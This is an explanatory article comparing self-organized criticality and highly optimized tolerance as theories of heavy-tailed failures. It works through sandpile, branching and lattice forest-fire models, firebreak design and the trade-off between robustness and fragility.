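# Highly optimized tolerance and self-organized criticality as explanations of fragility

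## Heavy-tailed losses and two meanings of fragility

Self-organized criticality (SOC) and highly optimized tolerance (HOT) are two theories of why most failures in some systems cause small losses and a few cause very large ones. The physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed SOC in 1987. On their account, a system that takes in stress slowly and releases it in bursts can reach, without outside adjustment, a state in which bursts may be of any size. Jean Carlson, a physicist, and John Doyle, a control engineer, proposed HOT in 1998 as a rival explanation for systems that engineers design or natural selection shapes. In HOT, a designer concentrates limited protection where trouble is common, and the rare large losses occur where protection is thin. Researchers have since applied one theory or the other to earthquakes, forest fires, power grids, computer networks and living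 cells.

Both theories try to explain why similar triggers can cause very different losses. Most lightning strikes in a forest burn a few trees or none, but occasionally a strike no different from the others burns the whole forest. Power grids show the same pattern. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle point out that a grid's connections and protective relays let it withstand most disturbances, but small, innocuous events can still set off failures that cost billions of dollars. The size of the trigger therefore predicts little about the size of the loss. The loss depends on the system's state when the trigger arrives, and the two theories disagree about how the system reached that state.

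### Power laws and their exponents

Many quantities, such as human height, stay close to a typical value. Losses from failures often vary much more widely, as city populations do. Newman compares heights with city populations in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. The tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American town or city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest.

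Marković and Gros (2013), in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if extremely large values are more likely than they would be under an exponential distribution, in which each further step in size cuts the remaining probability by the same factor. Several families of distribution qualify, the log-normal among them. The simplest is the power law, in which

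share of events of size l or more = (l / l₀)^(−α),

where l₀ is the smallest size at which the law holds. Few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, which is why researchers usually speak of a power-law tail.

A small exponent α means a heavy tail. The formula above counts all events of size l or larger, but physicists often quote the exponent of the density, which counts events close to size l, per unit of size. The density falls as l to the power −(α+1), because differentiating a power lowers its exponent by one, so a density exponent of 2.3 and a cumulative exponent of 1.3 may describe the same data. From here on, α always means the cumulative exponent. Newman uses α for the density exponent, so his figures below are reduced by one.

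If the exponent is α, a fraction 100^(−α) of the events that reach a given size also reach a size 100 times larger.

| α (cumulative) | Density exponent | Share that are also 100 times larger | Mean | Variance | Typical largest event when the record becomes ten times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 in 10 | infinite | infinite | grows 100-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 100 | infinite | infinite | grows 10-fold |
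| 2 | 3 | 1 in 10,000 | finite | infinite | grows about 3-fold |

Suppose a utility logs 1,000 outages of at least 100 customers each. If α is 0.5, about 100 of them should reach 10,000 customers and about 10 should reach a million. If α is 1, about 10 should reach 10,000 customers, and there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that the log contains an outage of at least a million. If α is 2, there is only a one-in-ten chance that it contains even an outage of at least 10,000. Under an exponential distribution in which outages exceed the 100-customer threshold by 100 customers on average, the odds that a given outage reaches 10,000 customers are about 1 in 10^43.

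The mean is infinite when α is 1 or less, and the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less. The reason is clearest if the possible losses are divided into tenfold ranges, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100. At α = 1 every range adds the same amount to the mean, because losses ten times larger are ten times rarer, so the sum over all ranges is infinite. At α = 0.5 each range adds about three times as much as the range below it. At α = 2 each range adds only a tenth as much as the range below it, and the mean is 2l₀. The variance depends on squared losses, and every range adds the same amount to the mean squared loss at α = 2.

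Every real record has a finite average. The divergence means, as Newman explains, that averages from different records can differ wildly, so the average of one record is a poor guide to the next. Real losses also have a maximum, since a fire can burn no more than the whole forest. This cap makes the mean finite, but for α below 1 it also largely determines the mean, so an insurer who does not know the size of the worst possible failure does not know the average failure either.

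Exponents in this range are common. Newman estimates α for twelve quantities, from word frequencies to earthquakes, and finds it below 2 for eight of them. It is below 1 for solar flares (0.83), wars (0.80) and family names (0.94). He considers the power law unconfirmed for some of the twelve.

Losses can be very unevenly distributed even when their mean is finite. When α is above 1, the worst fraction P of events accounts for a share P^((α−1)/α) of the total loss. The worst 1% of events account for 10% of it at α = 2 and about two thirds at α = 1.1.

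### Cascades, percolation and the critical point

A cascade is a failure that spreads from one component to others, and its size is the number of components that fail. The simplest model of when a cascade can spread comes from percolation theory, the study of when randomly filled sites on a lattice join into a cluster that spans it.

In a simple model of forest fires, each cell of a large square grid holds a tree with probability p, independently of the others. Trees in cells that share an edge belong to the same cluster. A spark then lands on a random cell. Nothing burns if the cell is empty, but if it holds a tree, the tree's whole cluster burns, because fire spreads between neighbouring cells and cannot jump a gap. The clusters are therefore the possible cascades.

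At p = 0.3, the trees stand alone or in small groups. The average fire burns a handful of them, even if the grid is made a thousand times larger. At p = 0.9, almost all the trees belong to one cluster that spans the grid, so most sparks burn nearly everything. On a large grid, the change between these regimes is sharp and occurs at p ≈ 0.5927. This density is the critical point, the parameter value above which a cascade can spread across the whole system.

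Newman gives a short argument that cluster sizes follow a power law exactly at the critical point. Away from that point, the average cluster size sets a scale, and clusters much larger than the average are rare. As p approaches the critical value, the average grows without limit, leaving the area of a single cell as the only scale. Redrawing the grid with coarser cells then leaves the large clusters looking statistically the same. The distribution of cluster sizes must therefore keep its shape, up to a constant factor, whatever the unit of area, and only a power law has that property. The argument covers only the large clusters, because coarsening wipes out the small ones.

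Percolation alone explains little about real forests or grids, because it gives a power law at only one density, the critical point. Newman remarks that it would be an odd coincidence if real-world parameters happened to fall on such a point. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld proposed that the system's own dynamics carry it to the critical point and hold it there, so no coincidence is needed. Carlson and Doyle's explanation doesn't need a critical point, because optimization in their lattice model produces power-law tails over a range of densities, including some well above the critical one.

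### Fragility as heavy-tailed loss and fragility as hypersensitivity

"Fragility" can mean two different things, which discussions of catastrophic failure often merge. The first is heavy-tailed loss, in which a system occasionally suffers an enormous loss from the kind of disturbance its designers planned for. The second is hypersensitivity, in which a disturbance nobody planned for, or a small flaw in the system's own structure, does disproportionate damage.

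*Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) gives a definition that helps distinguish the two meanings of fragility. A property of a system is robust if it stays the same under a stated set of perturbations, and fragile if it does not. A claim that a system is fragile is therefore incomplete unless it names the property and the perturbations. For heavy-tailed loss, the perturbations are familiar, and the property that fails to hold is a modest limit on the damage from any single event. For hypersensitivity, the perturbations are ones that were not planned for. The same system can easily be robust under one set of perturbations and fragile under another. Doyle uses the phrase "robust yet fragile" for systems that resist the perturbations they evolved or were built to resist, but break under others.

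The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which Alderson and Doyle quote as an example, illustrates hypersensitivity without involving the statistics of loss sizes. Ariane 5 carried two flight control computers so that it could survive the failure of one. Shortly after launch, a software fault crashed the primary computer. Control passed to the backup, which had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The fault was in code left over from Ariane 4 that the rocket did not need in that phase of flight. A second computer protects well against broken hardware, but not against a bug that both machines share.

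Heavy-tailed losses and hypersensitivity to small changes can each occur without the other, as model forests on a grid show. A randomly planted forest at the critical density has heavy-tailed losses, but Carlson and Doyle note that neither small changes to the planting nor a change in where sparks tend to fall alters its distribution of fire sizes. A forester who expects sparks with equal probability everywhere does best to cut the forest into equal blocks with firebreaks. Every fire then burns one block, so the losses have no heavy tail, but a single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through to the next block.

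Carlson and Doyle claim that HOT systems have both heavy-tailed losses and hypersensitivity, and they need a separate argument for each. They attribute heavy tails to a limited budget for barriers, which take up space or money. A good design therefore concentrates barriers where disturbances are frequent and accepts large unprotected regions where disturbances are rare. Hypersensitivity, they argue, comes from specialization, because an optimized layout is one of a tiny minority of possible layouts and performs well only while its barriers are intact and disturbances follow the pattern the designer assumed. Someone could accept either argument for a given system and reject the other.

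The two claims also need different evidence. A long record of losses is direct evidence about heavy tails but much weaker evidence about hypersensitivity, because the disturbance that nobody planned for may not have occurred yet. A better way to test for hypersensitivity is to change the system and observe the effect. Carlson and Doyle suggest that if small rearrangements, or small changes at the boundary, radically alter how a system behaves, it is probably a HOT system. They offer water pipes as a laboratory case. In a straight, smooth pipe the flow can stay free of turbulence up to a Reynolds number (a measure of how readily a flow turns turbulent) of about 100,000, while in rough and twisting pipes turbulence sets in below 1,000. The smooth pipe carries far more water at the same pressure, but its flow is hypersensitive to slight wall roughness and vibration.

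SOC is chiefly a theory of heavy-tailed loss. The critical state depends little on the details of the system, which was much of its appeal to physicists, so a single misplaced component is unlikely to matter. Alderson and Doyle do describe the critical configurations as fragile, but they call this fragility gratuitous, meaning that the system gets nothing in exchange for it. In a HOT system, fragility is a side effect of the mechanisms that make the system robust. On the lattice, even a modest amount of deliberate design raises performance well above that of a random forest at its critical point, but a forester whose layout is already optimal has to give up some timber to guard against faulty firebreaks or simultaneous sparks.

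### The dispute from 1987 to 2002

Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced SOC in 1987 with a computer model of a sandpile, and Bak popularized it in his 1996 book *How Nature Works*. How much he claimed for it is disputed. *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes four readings. The most modest is that some natural systems tune themselves to a critical point. The others are that SOC causes all fractals in nature, that it causes all power laws, and that it explains why history turns on accidents. To their knowledge, Bak never said that SOC causes all power laws, though they concede that many readers could easily have inferred it from the first chapter of his book. Carlson and Doyle argued against that inference in December 1998, in the letter that introduced HOT. They showed that power laws can arise in a lattice model with no critical state,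 and they called the power law the least important feature of HOT systems, well behind hypersensitivity and specialized structure. Their 2002 paper *Complexity and robustness* grew out of a National Academy of Sciences colloquium on self-organized complexity and set HOT directly against SOC. They have won the narrow argument about power laws. Watkins and colleagues, two of whom have written books on SOC, also consider it a logical error to treat every power law as a sign of criticality. They add that, outside computer models, no unambiguous evidence yet supports even the modest reading of SOC, although they think research is getting close to finding some.

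## How self-organized criticality produces large failures

Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld needed a system that reaches its critical point without anyone adjusting it. Their best-known example was a sandpile model with only a few rules.

### The sandpile

*Self-organized criticality* (Turcotte, 1999) describes the standard version of the sandpile model. Each cell of a square grid can hold up to three grains. At each step, one grain lands on a randomly chosen cell. A cell that reaches four grains topples, sending one grain to each of its four neighbours. Any neighbour that already held three grains now has four and topples in turn. The next grain lands only when the avalanche has ended and every cell holds three grains or fewer. Grains leave the grid only when a cell on the edge topples. Such a cell has fewer than four neighbours, so one grain falls off, or two if the cell is at a corner.

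Turcotte gives an example on a three-by-three grid. The grid held 24 grains, out of a possible 27, when another grain landed on the full centre cell. All nine cells toppled, the centre twice, and 12 of the 25 grains fell off the edge. The next grain also landed on a full cell, but only that cell toppled and a single grain fell off. The avalanches differed in size because the surrounding cells carried different loads.

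On a 50-by-50 grid, Turcotte finds that the number of avalanches covering A cells falls roughly as A to the power −1.03. This is a density exponent, so α is close to zero, and avalanches of 10 to 100 cells are almost as common as avalanches of 1 to 10.

The pile settles into this state because it loses more grains when its load is heavier. In a lightly loaded pile, avalanches soon run into cells with spare room and stop before the edge, so nearly every new grain stays. As the load grows, more avalanches reach the edge and shed grains. The load therefore rises when it is low and falls when it is high, until on average one grain leaves for each that arrives.

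On a large grid, that balance requires large avalanches. A grain that lands near the middle can be offset only if topplings pass grains to the edge, so the average number of topplings per added grain must grow with the grid. Yet most avalanches stay small, because the settled pile holds an average of 2.125 grains per cell and many cells can take another grain without toppling. The high average therefore has to come from rare, very large avalanches.

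### Critical branching

A simpler model leaves out the geometry and keeps only the chain of triggering. Bouchaud (2024), in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, applies it to sandpiles, epidemics, brain activity and waves of bankruptcy. Each failing unit triggers R₀ others on average, so one initial failure leads to R₀ more, then R₀², and so on. If R₀ is below 1, the mean cascade size is 1/(1−R₀) units, which is 10 at R₀ = 0.9 and 100 at R₀ = 0.99.

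Close to R₀ = 1, the density of large cascades of size S is proportional to

S^(−3/2) × exp(−(1−R₀)² S).

The exponential factor makes cascades much larger than about 1/(1−R₀)² very rare. That size is roughly 100 units at R₀ = 0.9 and 10,000 at R₀ = 0.99, so the largest likely cascade grows 100-fold while the average cascade grows 10-fold. An operator who tracks only average losses would underestimate how fast the largest likely loss is growing.

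At R₀ = 1, the exponential factor disappears, leaving a power law with α = 0.5. The mean cascade size is therefore infinite, although every cascade eventually stops. Above R₀ = 1, a cascade may run through the whole system, and just above the critical point the probability of this grows in proportion to R₀ − 1. Bouchaud adds that size grows as the square of duration, so a cascade 100 times as large lasts about 10 times as long.

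The branching model assumes that a cascade never returns to a unit it has already hit, which is a fair approximation on many networks. Marković and Gros report that sandpiles on random networks, and on grids with some long-range shortcuts, follow the branching exponent. On an ordinary flat grid, avalanches do return to units they have already hit, and no single exponent fits them all. Counting topplings, Marković and Gros fit small avalanches with α = 0.15 and large ones with α = 0.31. Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that no one has fully determined the scaling of the original sandpile. They consider the Manna model, a variant in which toppling grains move to randomly chosen neighbours, a much clearer case of SOC.

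### Why R₀ = 1 attracts the system

Branching alone produces a power law only at one special value of R₀, and, like percolation, it doesn't explain how a system reaches its special value. Zapperi, Lauritsen and Stanley solved this problem in *Self-Organized Branching Processes* by letting the cascades change R₀.

In a simplified version, each unit is either empty or holds one grain, and a grain arriving at a loaded unit makes it topple and send two grains on to two new units. If a share p of the units is loaded, then R₀ = 2p. When a grain drops into the top of a branching tree with n levels, an average of R₀ⁿ grains fall out of the bottom, so the load changes by an average of 1 − R₀ⁿ. With 20 levels, about 0.12 grains leave for each one added at R₀ = 0.9, so the load rises, while about 6.7 leave at R₀ = 1.1, so the load falls. The two flows balance only at R₀ = 1. In a deeper tree, a smaller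 departure from 1 produces an equally strong correction, so large systems stay closer to the critical point than small ones. In the simulations in *Self-organization without conservation* (2009), which use trees of 63 to about 8 million units, such a process organizes itself to its critical point.

Bouchaud illustrates the same feedback with an epidemic. When a virus spreads with R₀ above 1, people take precautions, and R₀ falls, perhaps below 1. The epidemic then slows, people relax, and R₀ rises again. He thinks the process plausibly settles near R₀ = 1, where people hold the disease in check with the fewest restrictions. He also sees a conflict between efficiency and resilience in economies, where competition can have a similar effect.

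Whether a sandpile settles exactly at a critical point is a harder mathematical question. One can define the critical point using a closed pile, which neither gains nor loses grains, as the density below which topplings die out and above which they go on forever. Theorists conjectured in the late 1990s that an open pile, which gains and loses grains, settles at the same density. This was slightly wrong for the original sandpile, which settles at 2.125 grains per cell when open, while simulations put the closed pile's threshold at about 2.125288. *Activated random walk exhibits self-organized criticality* (Hoffman, Johnson and Meisel, 2026) attributes the difference to the lasting effect of the pile's starting arrangement, which still influences the pile when it reaches the threshold density. The pile then drifts slowly to a different value.

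The discrepancy is far too small to matter for the size of failures, but because of it, no one had proved the full picture of SOC in any model until Hoffman and colleagues did so for activated random walk. In this model, particles wander along a line, fall asleep when alone, and wake when another particle visits them. Sleeping particles build up as new ones arrive, and particles leave only at the ends of the line. *The hockey-stick conjecture for activated random walk* (2024) had already proved that the density rises steadily to a certain value and stays there. The newer work proves that this value equals the closed system's critical density, and that by the time the system reaches it, its state no longer depends on how it started.

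They prove that large avalanches are common by adding k particles at the centre, one at a time, and letting each avalanche finish. A site can hold only one sleeping particle, so the k particles cannot all come to rest close to the centre, and at least one avalanche must have covered k/2 sites or more. In the settled state all k avalanches have the same size distribution, so each has at least a 1/k chance of covering k/2 sites or more. On a long enough line, at least one avalanche in 200 covers 100 sites or more, and in general the tail is at least as heavy as a power law with α = 1. The results on density and memory hold only in one dimension so far.

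### Sweeping through the instability

A system can also produce a power law by repeatedly passing through the critical point without settling there. In Bouchaud's version, sand falls slowly on a flat surface and R₀ rises with the slope. While R₀ is below 1, avalanches are small and leave the overall slope unchanged. Once R₀ exceeds 1, each rolling grain has a chance of starting a landslide, which flattens the pile, returns R₀ to zero and restarts the cycle.

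Over many cycles, the pile spends equal time at every value of R₀ between 0 and 1. Cascades of size S are likely only while R₀ is within about 1/√S of 1, which for a cascade of 10,000 means within 0.01. The fraction of time the pile spends that close to the critical point falls as S^(−1/2). Multiplying this by the branching density S^(−3/2) gives an overall density of S^(−2), or α = 1. This tail is thinner than that of a pile that stays at the critical point.

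The landslides that reset the pile involve most of the system, so they form a separate hump at the far end of the distribution, in addition to this power law. Bouchaud mentions the name "dragon kings" for them. Extrapolating the power law from smaller events would underestimate the risk of total collapse. The hump depends on how far past R₀ = 1 the pile gets before it collapses. In Bouchaud's equations, the pile gets further when the slope builds up quickly or when grains seldom start to roll.

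Similar humps appear in models of earthquake faults, in which springs drag an array of blocks across a rough surface. Carlson studied such a model with James Langer in 1989, before she and Doyle proposed HOT. Turcotte reports that the smaller slips followed a power law, but that events in which every block moved were far too common to fit it. Later simulations of arrays of 400, 900 and 1,600 blocks each showed a separate peak for events that moved the whole array.

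Bouchaud counts sweeping as a form of SOC, while Watkins and colleagues list it among the alternatives because the system never tunes itself to one value. They cite rainfall as a possible case. Rain starts abruptly at a critical density of water vapour, but evaporation can raise the density above this value and showers can bring it back below, so the atmosphere hovers around it. The hump matters more for risk than the label does, because total collapses are a regular part of a sweeping system's cycle.

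### The conditions, and the kind of fragility they produce

SOC requires a slow supply of load, parts that hold their load until it crosses a threshold, and a release much faster than the build-up. Without thresholds, load would leak away smoothly instead of in bursts. If new load came in during an avalanche, separate avalanches would merge into continuous activity. Earthquakes fit the pattern well. Turcotte notes that stress builds up over hundreds or thousands of years and is released in seconds.

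Watkins and colleagues propose that such conditions are sufficient for SOC but admit the list may be incomplete. The Drossel–Schwabl forest-fire model appears to meet them but lacks proper scaling. Some critics have asked whether slow driving is itself a form of tuning, since in the models something has to hold back the next grain until the avalanche is over.

The size of avalanches also depends on where load leaves the system. In the sandpile, grains vanish only at the edge. If each toppling instead destroyed a hundredth of a grain on average, about 100 topplings per added grain would balance the supply, however large the grid, and system-wide avalanches would not be needed. Marković and Gros confirm that losses inside the system give avalanches a characteristic size, and a later paper on self-organized branching processes shows that the branching version then settles below its critical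 point. Extra loading between avalanches can bring such a system back towards criticality, but someone has to choose the amount carefully, and even then the system only hovers near the critical point. Marković and Gros point out that internal losses are common in real systems, so this seriously limits where SOC applies.

Where the conditions do hold, investigators will find nothing unusual about the trigger of a large failure, just as the grain that empties half the pile is like any other grain. Bak and Tang argued that an earthquake's size depends on minor details of the crust far from where it starts, details nobody could measure well enough to forecast it. In 1995, Bak and Maya Paczuski concluded, in a passage Watkins and colleagues quote, that if one could rerun history with slightly different random noise, some catastrophes would disappear but others would inevitably take their place.

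Past avalanches can still help estimate the odds of a large one, although they can't be used to identify the next trigger. A large avalanche removes load that the pile needs time to replace, so a second very large one may be unlikely soon afterward.

The arrangement of parts in an SOC system is also generic. No one chose which cells would be loaded, and many other arrangements would give the same distribution of avalanches. Strengthening one cell, or finding the one that toppled first, therefore does little to protect the system. The overall load and how it leaves the system are what matter.

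### Real piles

Physicists soon tested the theory on real sand, either dropping grains onto a pile or slowly turning a half-filled drum. In the traditional view, the slope steepens to a maximum angle, one large slide lowers it, and the cycle repeats. SOC instead predicted avalanches of all sizes. In the experiments Turcotte surveys, several groups saw regular large slides, and others saw something close to a power law. One experiment found power laws in small piles but not in large ones, which is hard to reconcile with SOC's prediction that the power law should extend further as the system grows.

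Inertia is a likely cause. In the model, a grain stops as soon as it reaches a cell with room, but real sand gathers speed and slides past places where it could have stopped. A slide can therefore leave the slope well below the critical angle, and the pile then builds up again, much as in the sweeping cycle.

Frette, Christensen, Malthe-Sørenssen and colleagues (1996), in *Avalanche dynamics in a pile of rice*, found SOC in piles of elongated rice grains, which lose momentum quickly, but not in piles of rounder grains. Frette and colleagues concluded that SOC is less universal than its inventors had supposed, and that whether it occurs depends on how the moving grains lose energy.

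Later experiments strengthened the case for rice. *Avalanche dynamics, surface roughening, and self-organized criticality* reports a three-dimensional pile with α of about 0.21, in which the largest avalanches grew almost as the square of the pile's width. That growth is better evidence of self-organized criticality than a straight line on a graph, because avalanches with a built-in typical size would not grow with the pile. *Relation between self-organized criticality and grain aspect ratio in granular piles* (2012) compared rice, lentils, quinoa and mung beans. Avalanches in three of the four seemed to follow power laws, but only rice also passed tests of how avalanches scale with pile size and how the exponents relate to one another.

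SOC's defenders have answered the failures with sand in two ways. Watkins and colleagues suggest that the sandpile was only ever a memory aid, and that the first papers also discussed coupled pendulums. They also point to the rice experiments and to the Oslo model, a computer model of a rice pile, as a better match between theory and experiment. Both replies are reasonable, but they weaken the claim that SOC is insensitive to detail. That insensitivity was supposed to explain why critical behaviour is so common in nature, yet in these experiments the shape of a grain was enough to remove the behaviour. Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear to them why SOC is so rarely seen when it should appear under generic conditions.

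## How highly optimized tolerance produces large failures

In a sandpile model, no one chooses which cells carry a load. Carlson and Doyle studied the effect of deliberate design on a similar lattice. They took the forest model from percolation theory and arranged its trees to save as much timber as possible from fire.

### The forest and its yield

The grid has 32 by 32 cells, and a single spark burns whichever cluster it hits, as before. The yield is the average density of trees left standing:

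yield = density of trees − average share of the grid that burns.

The forester knows the spark distribution, perhaps from records of past fires, but not where the next spark will land. In Carlson and Doyle's main example, sparks are most common in the top-left corner. The probability of a spark in row i and column j is proportional to

2^(−[(1 + i/32)/0.4]²) × 2^(−[(0.5 + j/32)/0.2]²).

Each factor is the tail of a Gaussian, or bell curve, so the probability of a spark falls very quickly with distance from the corner. More than 90% of sparks land in the 8-by-8 patch at the corner, and only about 3 in 1,000 land outside the top-left quarter of the grid. Carlson and Doyle chose a Gaussian because it is far from a power law, so a power law in the fire sizes could not simply come from one in the sparks.

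A forester who plants at random can set only the density p. On a very large grid, the yield is then p − P∞², where P∞ is the share of cells in the spanning cluster. The square appears because a spark hits that cluster with probability P∞ and then burns a share P∞ of the grid. Below the critical density of 0.5927 there is no spanning cluster, and the yield equals the density. As the density rises above that point, the spanning cluster soon includes most of the trees, and at p = 0.9 the yield is only about 0.09. The highest yield from random planting is therefore about 0.59, at the critical density. On a 32-by-32 grid the peak is lower and less sharp.

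### Straight firebreaks

In Carlson and Doyle's first design, trees fill the grid except for straight horizontal and vertical lines of empty cells. The designer chooses how many lines to cut and where.

If sparks are equally likely everywhere, the best grid has two firebreaks in each direction, which divide the forest into nine blocks of 100 trees. The average loss is 88 trees per spark, counting sparks that hit bare ground, and the yield is 0.79. Another firebreak would replace 30 trees and save only about 26 on average.

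With the skewed sparks, one firebreak in each direction is enough. A firebreak along the seventh row and another along the fourth column divide the forest into four blocks of very different sizes.

| Block | Trees | Share of sparks | Contribution to average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 18 | 74% | 13 trees |
| Bottom left | 75 | 9% | 6 trees |
| Top right | 168 | 6% | 10 trees |
| Bottom right | 700 | 0.7% | 5 trees |

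The average loss is 34 trees, and the yield is about 0.91. The largest stand holds nearly three quarters of the timber and has no firebreaks inside it, because they would take up more trees than they would save. A firebreak across the middle of the lower blocks would take up 31 trees and save about 6. Even in the best position, close to the corner, a third firebreak would save only about 16.

The heavy tail arises because optimization allows large fires as long as they are rare enough to keep their share of the average loss in line with that of small ones. The blocks differ almost 40-fold in size, but their contributions to the average loss differ less than threefold. If one block contributed far more than the others, moving a firebreak to shrink it would usually raise the yield. The Gaussian distribution of sparks determines how far from the corner a stand must be before it can safely be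 large. In the stand's contribution to the average loss, its size offsets the rarity of sparks there.

Four blocks are too few to show a power law. Carlson and Doyle found power-law tails for Gaussian, exponential and Cauchy spark distributions. They also checked that the tails extend on larger grids, numerically and in some cases analytically. The exponent depends on further assumptions about how barriers limit losses.

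### Greedy planting

In the second design, a computer starts with an empty grid and no plan for firebreaks. It adds one tree at a time, always in the cell that gives the highest expected yield.

Each new tree adds one to the stock but may also connect separate clusters. Suppose a tree would join two clusters of 20 trees. If 1% of sparks land in each cluster, joining them adds about 0.4 trees to the average loss, so the tree is worth planting. At 5%, the added loss is about 2 trees, and the cell is better left empty. Even small clusters are therefore too dangerous to join where sparks are common, but where sparks are rare, clusters can merge into stands of hundreds of trees before the next join would lose more than it gains. The cells left empty form firebreaks without any rule requiring them.

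The method examines very few of the possible layouts. When half the grid is planted, it compares 512 places for the next tree, although 512 trees can be arranged on the grid in more than 10^306 ways. It still reaches yields above 0.9 in Carlson and Doyle's simulations, producing compact stands of trees behind well-defined barriers. The yield eventually falls, once every remaining empty cell is more useful as a firebreak than as a place for a tree.

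Nothing special happens as the forest passes the critical density. Somewhat below the density with the best yield, the risky corner is a checkerboard of single trees, and fire sizes already have a power-law tail.

A designer needs far less control than this to beat random planting. *Design degrees of freedom and mechanisms for complexity* (Reynolds, Carlson and Doyle, 2002) describes a series of forests that differ in how many quantities the designer can adjust. Optimizing a single quantity leads to the critical density, while optimizing more produces increasingly refined patterns of cells. The gain from a second quantity can be large. On the 32-by-32 grid, a forester who clears the 8-by-8 patch at the corner and plants all the remaining cells gets a yield of about 0.87, although about 7% of sparks then destroy the entire forest.

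### Selection with a short memory

Greedy planting resembles natural selection because it improves a layout in small steps, but the algorithm uses the full spark distribution at every step, whereas organisms encounter disturbances one at a time. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) tested how much this difference matters by letting 1,000 lattices of 16 by 16 cells reproduce, mutate and compete for space.

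Half of the lattices were "tortoises", whose fitness was their average yield over all possible sparks. The others were "hares", whose fitness in each generation was the density left after a single random spark. Lattices with fitness below 0.4 died. Both kinds began as random layouts and evolved straight barriers around compact stands, with most barriers in the corner where sparks were common. In repeated runs the barriers ended up in different places, but the stands had similar sizes and chances of burning.

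The tortoises also kept a barrier in the region where sparks were rare. The hares lost theirs, because in most generations it only used space where trees could have grown. The hares usually outcompeted the tortoises until a spark hit the unprotected region and killed nearly all the hares. Zhou and colleagues reserved places for the 50 fittest lattices of each kind, so the hares recovered and the cycle repeated.

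In simulations on 64-by-64 lattices, the tortoises optimized their layouts for the whole spark distribution, and their losses had a power-law tail. The hares judged layouts on too little experience, so their losses had a heavier tail, with a bump from an excess of large losses, much like the hump in a sweeping sandpile.

### The four features

Carlson and Doyle list four features of a HOT state:

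1. High performance, and robustness to the uncertainties the design allows for.
2. Hypersensitivity to design flaws and to disturbances the design does not allow for.
3. Specialized, structured arrangements that would almost never arise at random.
4. Power laws in the sizes of losses.

The forest with a cleared corner supports Carlson and Doyle's view that power laws are "the least consequential" of the four features of highly optimized tolerance. The forest has the other three: a high yield, a heavy dependence on sparks landing in the corner, and a layout that random planting would almost never produce. But its fire sizes don't follow a power law, because a spark burns either nothing or every tree.

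Carlson and Doyle describe the model as "at best remotely connected with forest management", but they see the same four features in highways, computer networks and organisms. Lanes, ramps and drivers who brake to avoid collisions let a highway carry far more traffic than cars moving at random could, but one accident that blocks a lane can hold up thousands of people. The letter includes no measurements of the four features in any of these systems, and Carlson and Doyle admit that the role of design in them is hard to quantify. The lattice shows that optimization can produce all four features together, but not whether it did so in a particular highway or cell.

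### Flaws, shifted sparks and the right baseline

The forest with one firebreak in each direction shows how much damage an unplanned change can do. If a tree grows in the vertical firebreak, between the 18 trees in the corner and the 168 trees to their right, the two stands become one stand of 187 trees. About 80% of sparks now land in this stand, and the average loss rises from 34 trees to about 160.

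If the firebreaks are intact but sparks become equally likely everywhere, each stand burns with a frequency proportional to its area. The 700-tree stand burns after 68% of sparks and the 18-tree stand after 2%. Carlson and Doyle find the same reversal in general, with the frequency of fires rising in proportion to their size when sparks fall uniformly on a layout optimized for a Gaussian distribution.

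The table shows the trees lost per spark in this forest and several others, under the skewed spark distribution this forest was designed for and under a uniform one.

| Forest | Density | Loss, skewed sparks | Yield, skewed sparks | Loss, uniform sparks | Yield, uniform sparks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random planting | 0.94 | about 900 | 0.06 | about 900 | 0.06 |
| One firebreak each way | 0.94 | 34 | 0.91 | 512 | 0.44 |
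| The same, with one stray tree | 0.94 | about 160 | 0.78 | 518 | 0.43 |
| One double-width firebreak each way | 0.88 | 23 | 0.86 | 441 | 0.45 |
| Nine equal blocks | 0.88 | 99 | 0.78 | 88 | 0.79 |

Whether optimization made the forest fragile depends on what it is compared with. The designed forest is fragile relative to its own normal performance, because uniform sparks multiply its average loss by 15. But it is still much safer than a random forest of the same density, even after the sparks have shifted or a stray tree has breached a firebreak. The random forest is insensitive to both changes only because it already loses nearly everything to almost any spark. Similarly, of the forests whose fire sizes Carlson and Doyle compare in their simulations, the random one had the largest average fires, despite having the lowest density.

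Comparing forests at equal density is not always fair, however, because a sensible forester planting at random without firebreaks would choose a density much lower than 0.94. A random forest at half density would yield slightly more than the designed forest under uniform sparks, but far less under the skewed sparks. Design does the most harm when it encourages people to pack a system more densely and the disturbances then change.

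Sensitivity to stray trees and shifted sparks is the kind of side effect Alderson and Doyle describe, but it doesn't mean the losses are larger than they would have been without any design.

A designer can also recover some of the robustness by accepting a lower yield. Doubling the width of the firebreaks lowers the yield from 0.91 to 0.86, and no single stray tree can then breach them. Wider firebreaks do little against uniform sparks, which require a different layout. The nine equal blocks sacrifice more yield under the skewed sparks but perform almost equally well under either distribution. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers often make this kind of trade by stopping short of the peak yield. In their 2002 paper, they go further, describing specialized structure and robust-yet-fragile behaviour as "inevitably intertwined". The lattice supports a weaker version of that claim. Any layout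 tuned to particular sparks does worse under some others, but how much worse depends on how much yield the designer gives up.

### How a HOT state differs from an SOC state

| | SOC | HOT |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Settles at or near the critical density | Can take a range of densities, including some well above the critical one |
| Structure | Generic arrangement with ragged, fractal clusters | Rare arrangement with compact stands behind unbroken barriers |
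| Spark distribution | Has no effect on the distribution of fire sizes | Determines where the barriers go, and large fires become common if it shifts |
| Small rearrangements | Leave the distribution of fire sizes unchanged | Can join two stands and multiply the average loss |

In their letter, Carlson and Doyle use a random forest planted at the critical density as the critical state. That forest is not self-organized, so the entries about sparks and rearrangements describe random percolation and may not hold exactly for every SOC model. In their longer 1999 paper, they add sandpiles to the comparison and report that design completely changes how that model behaves too.

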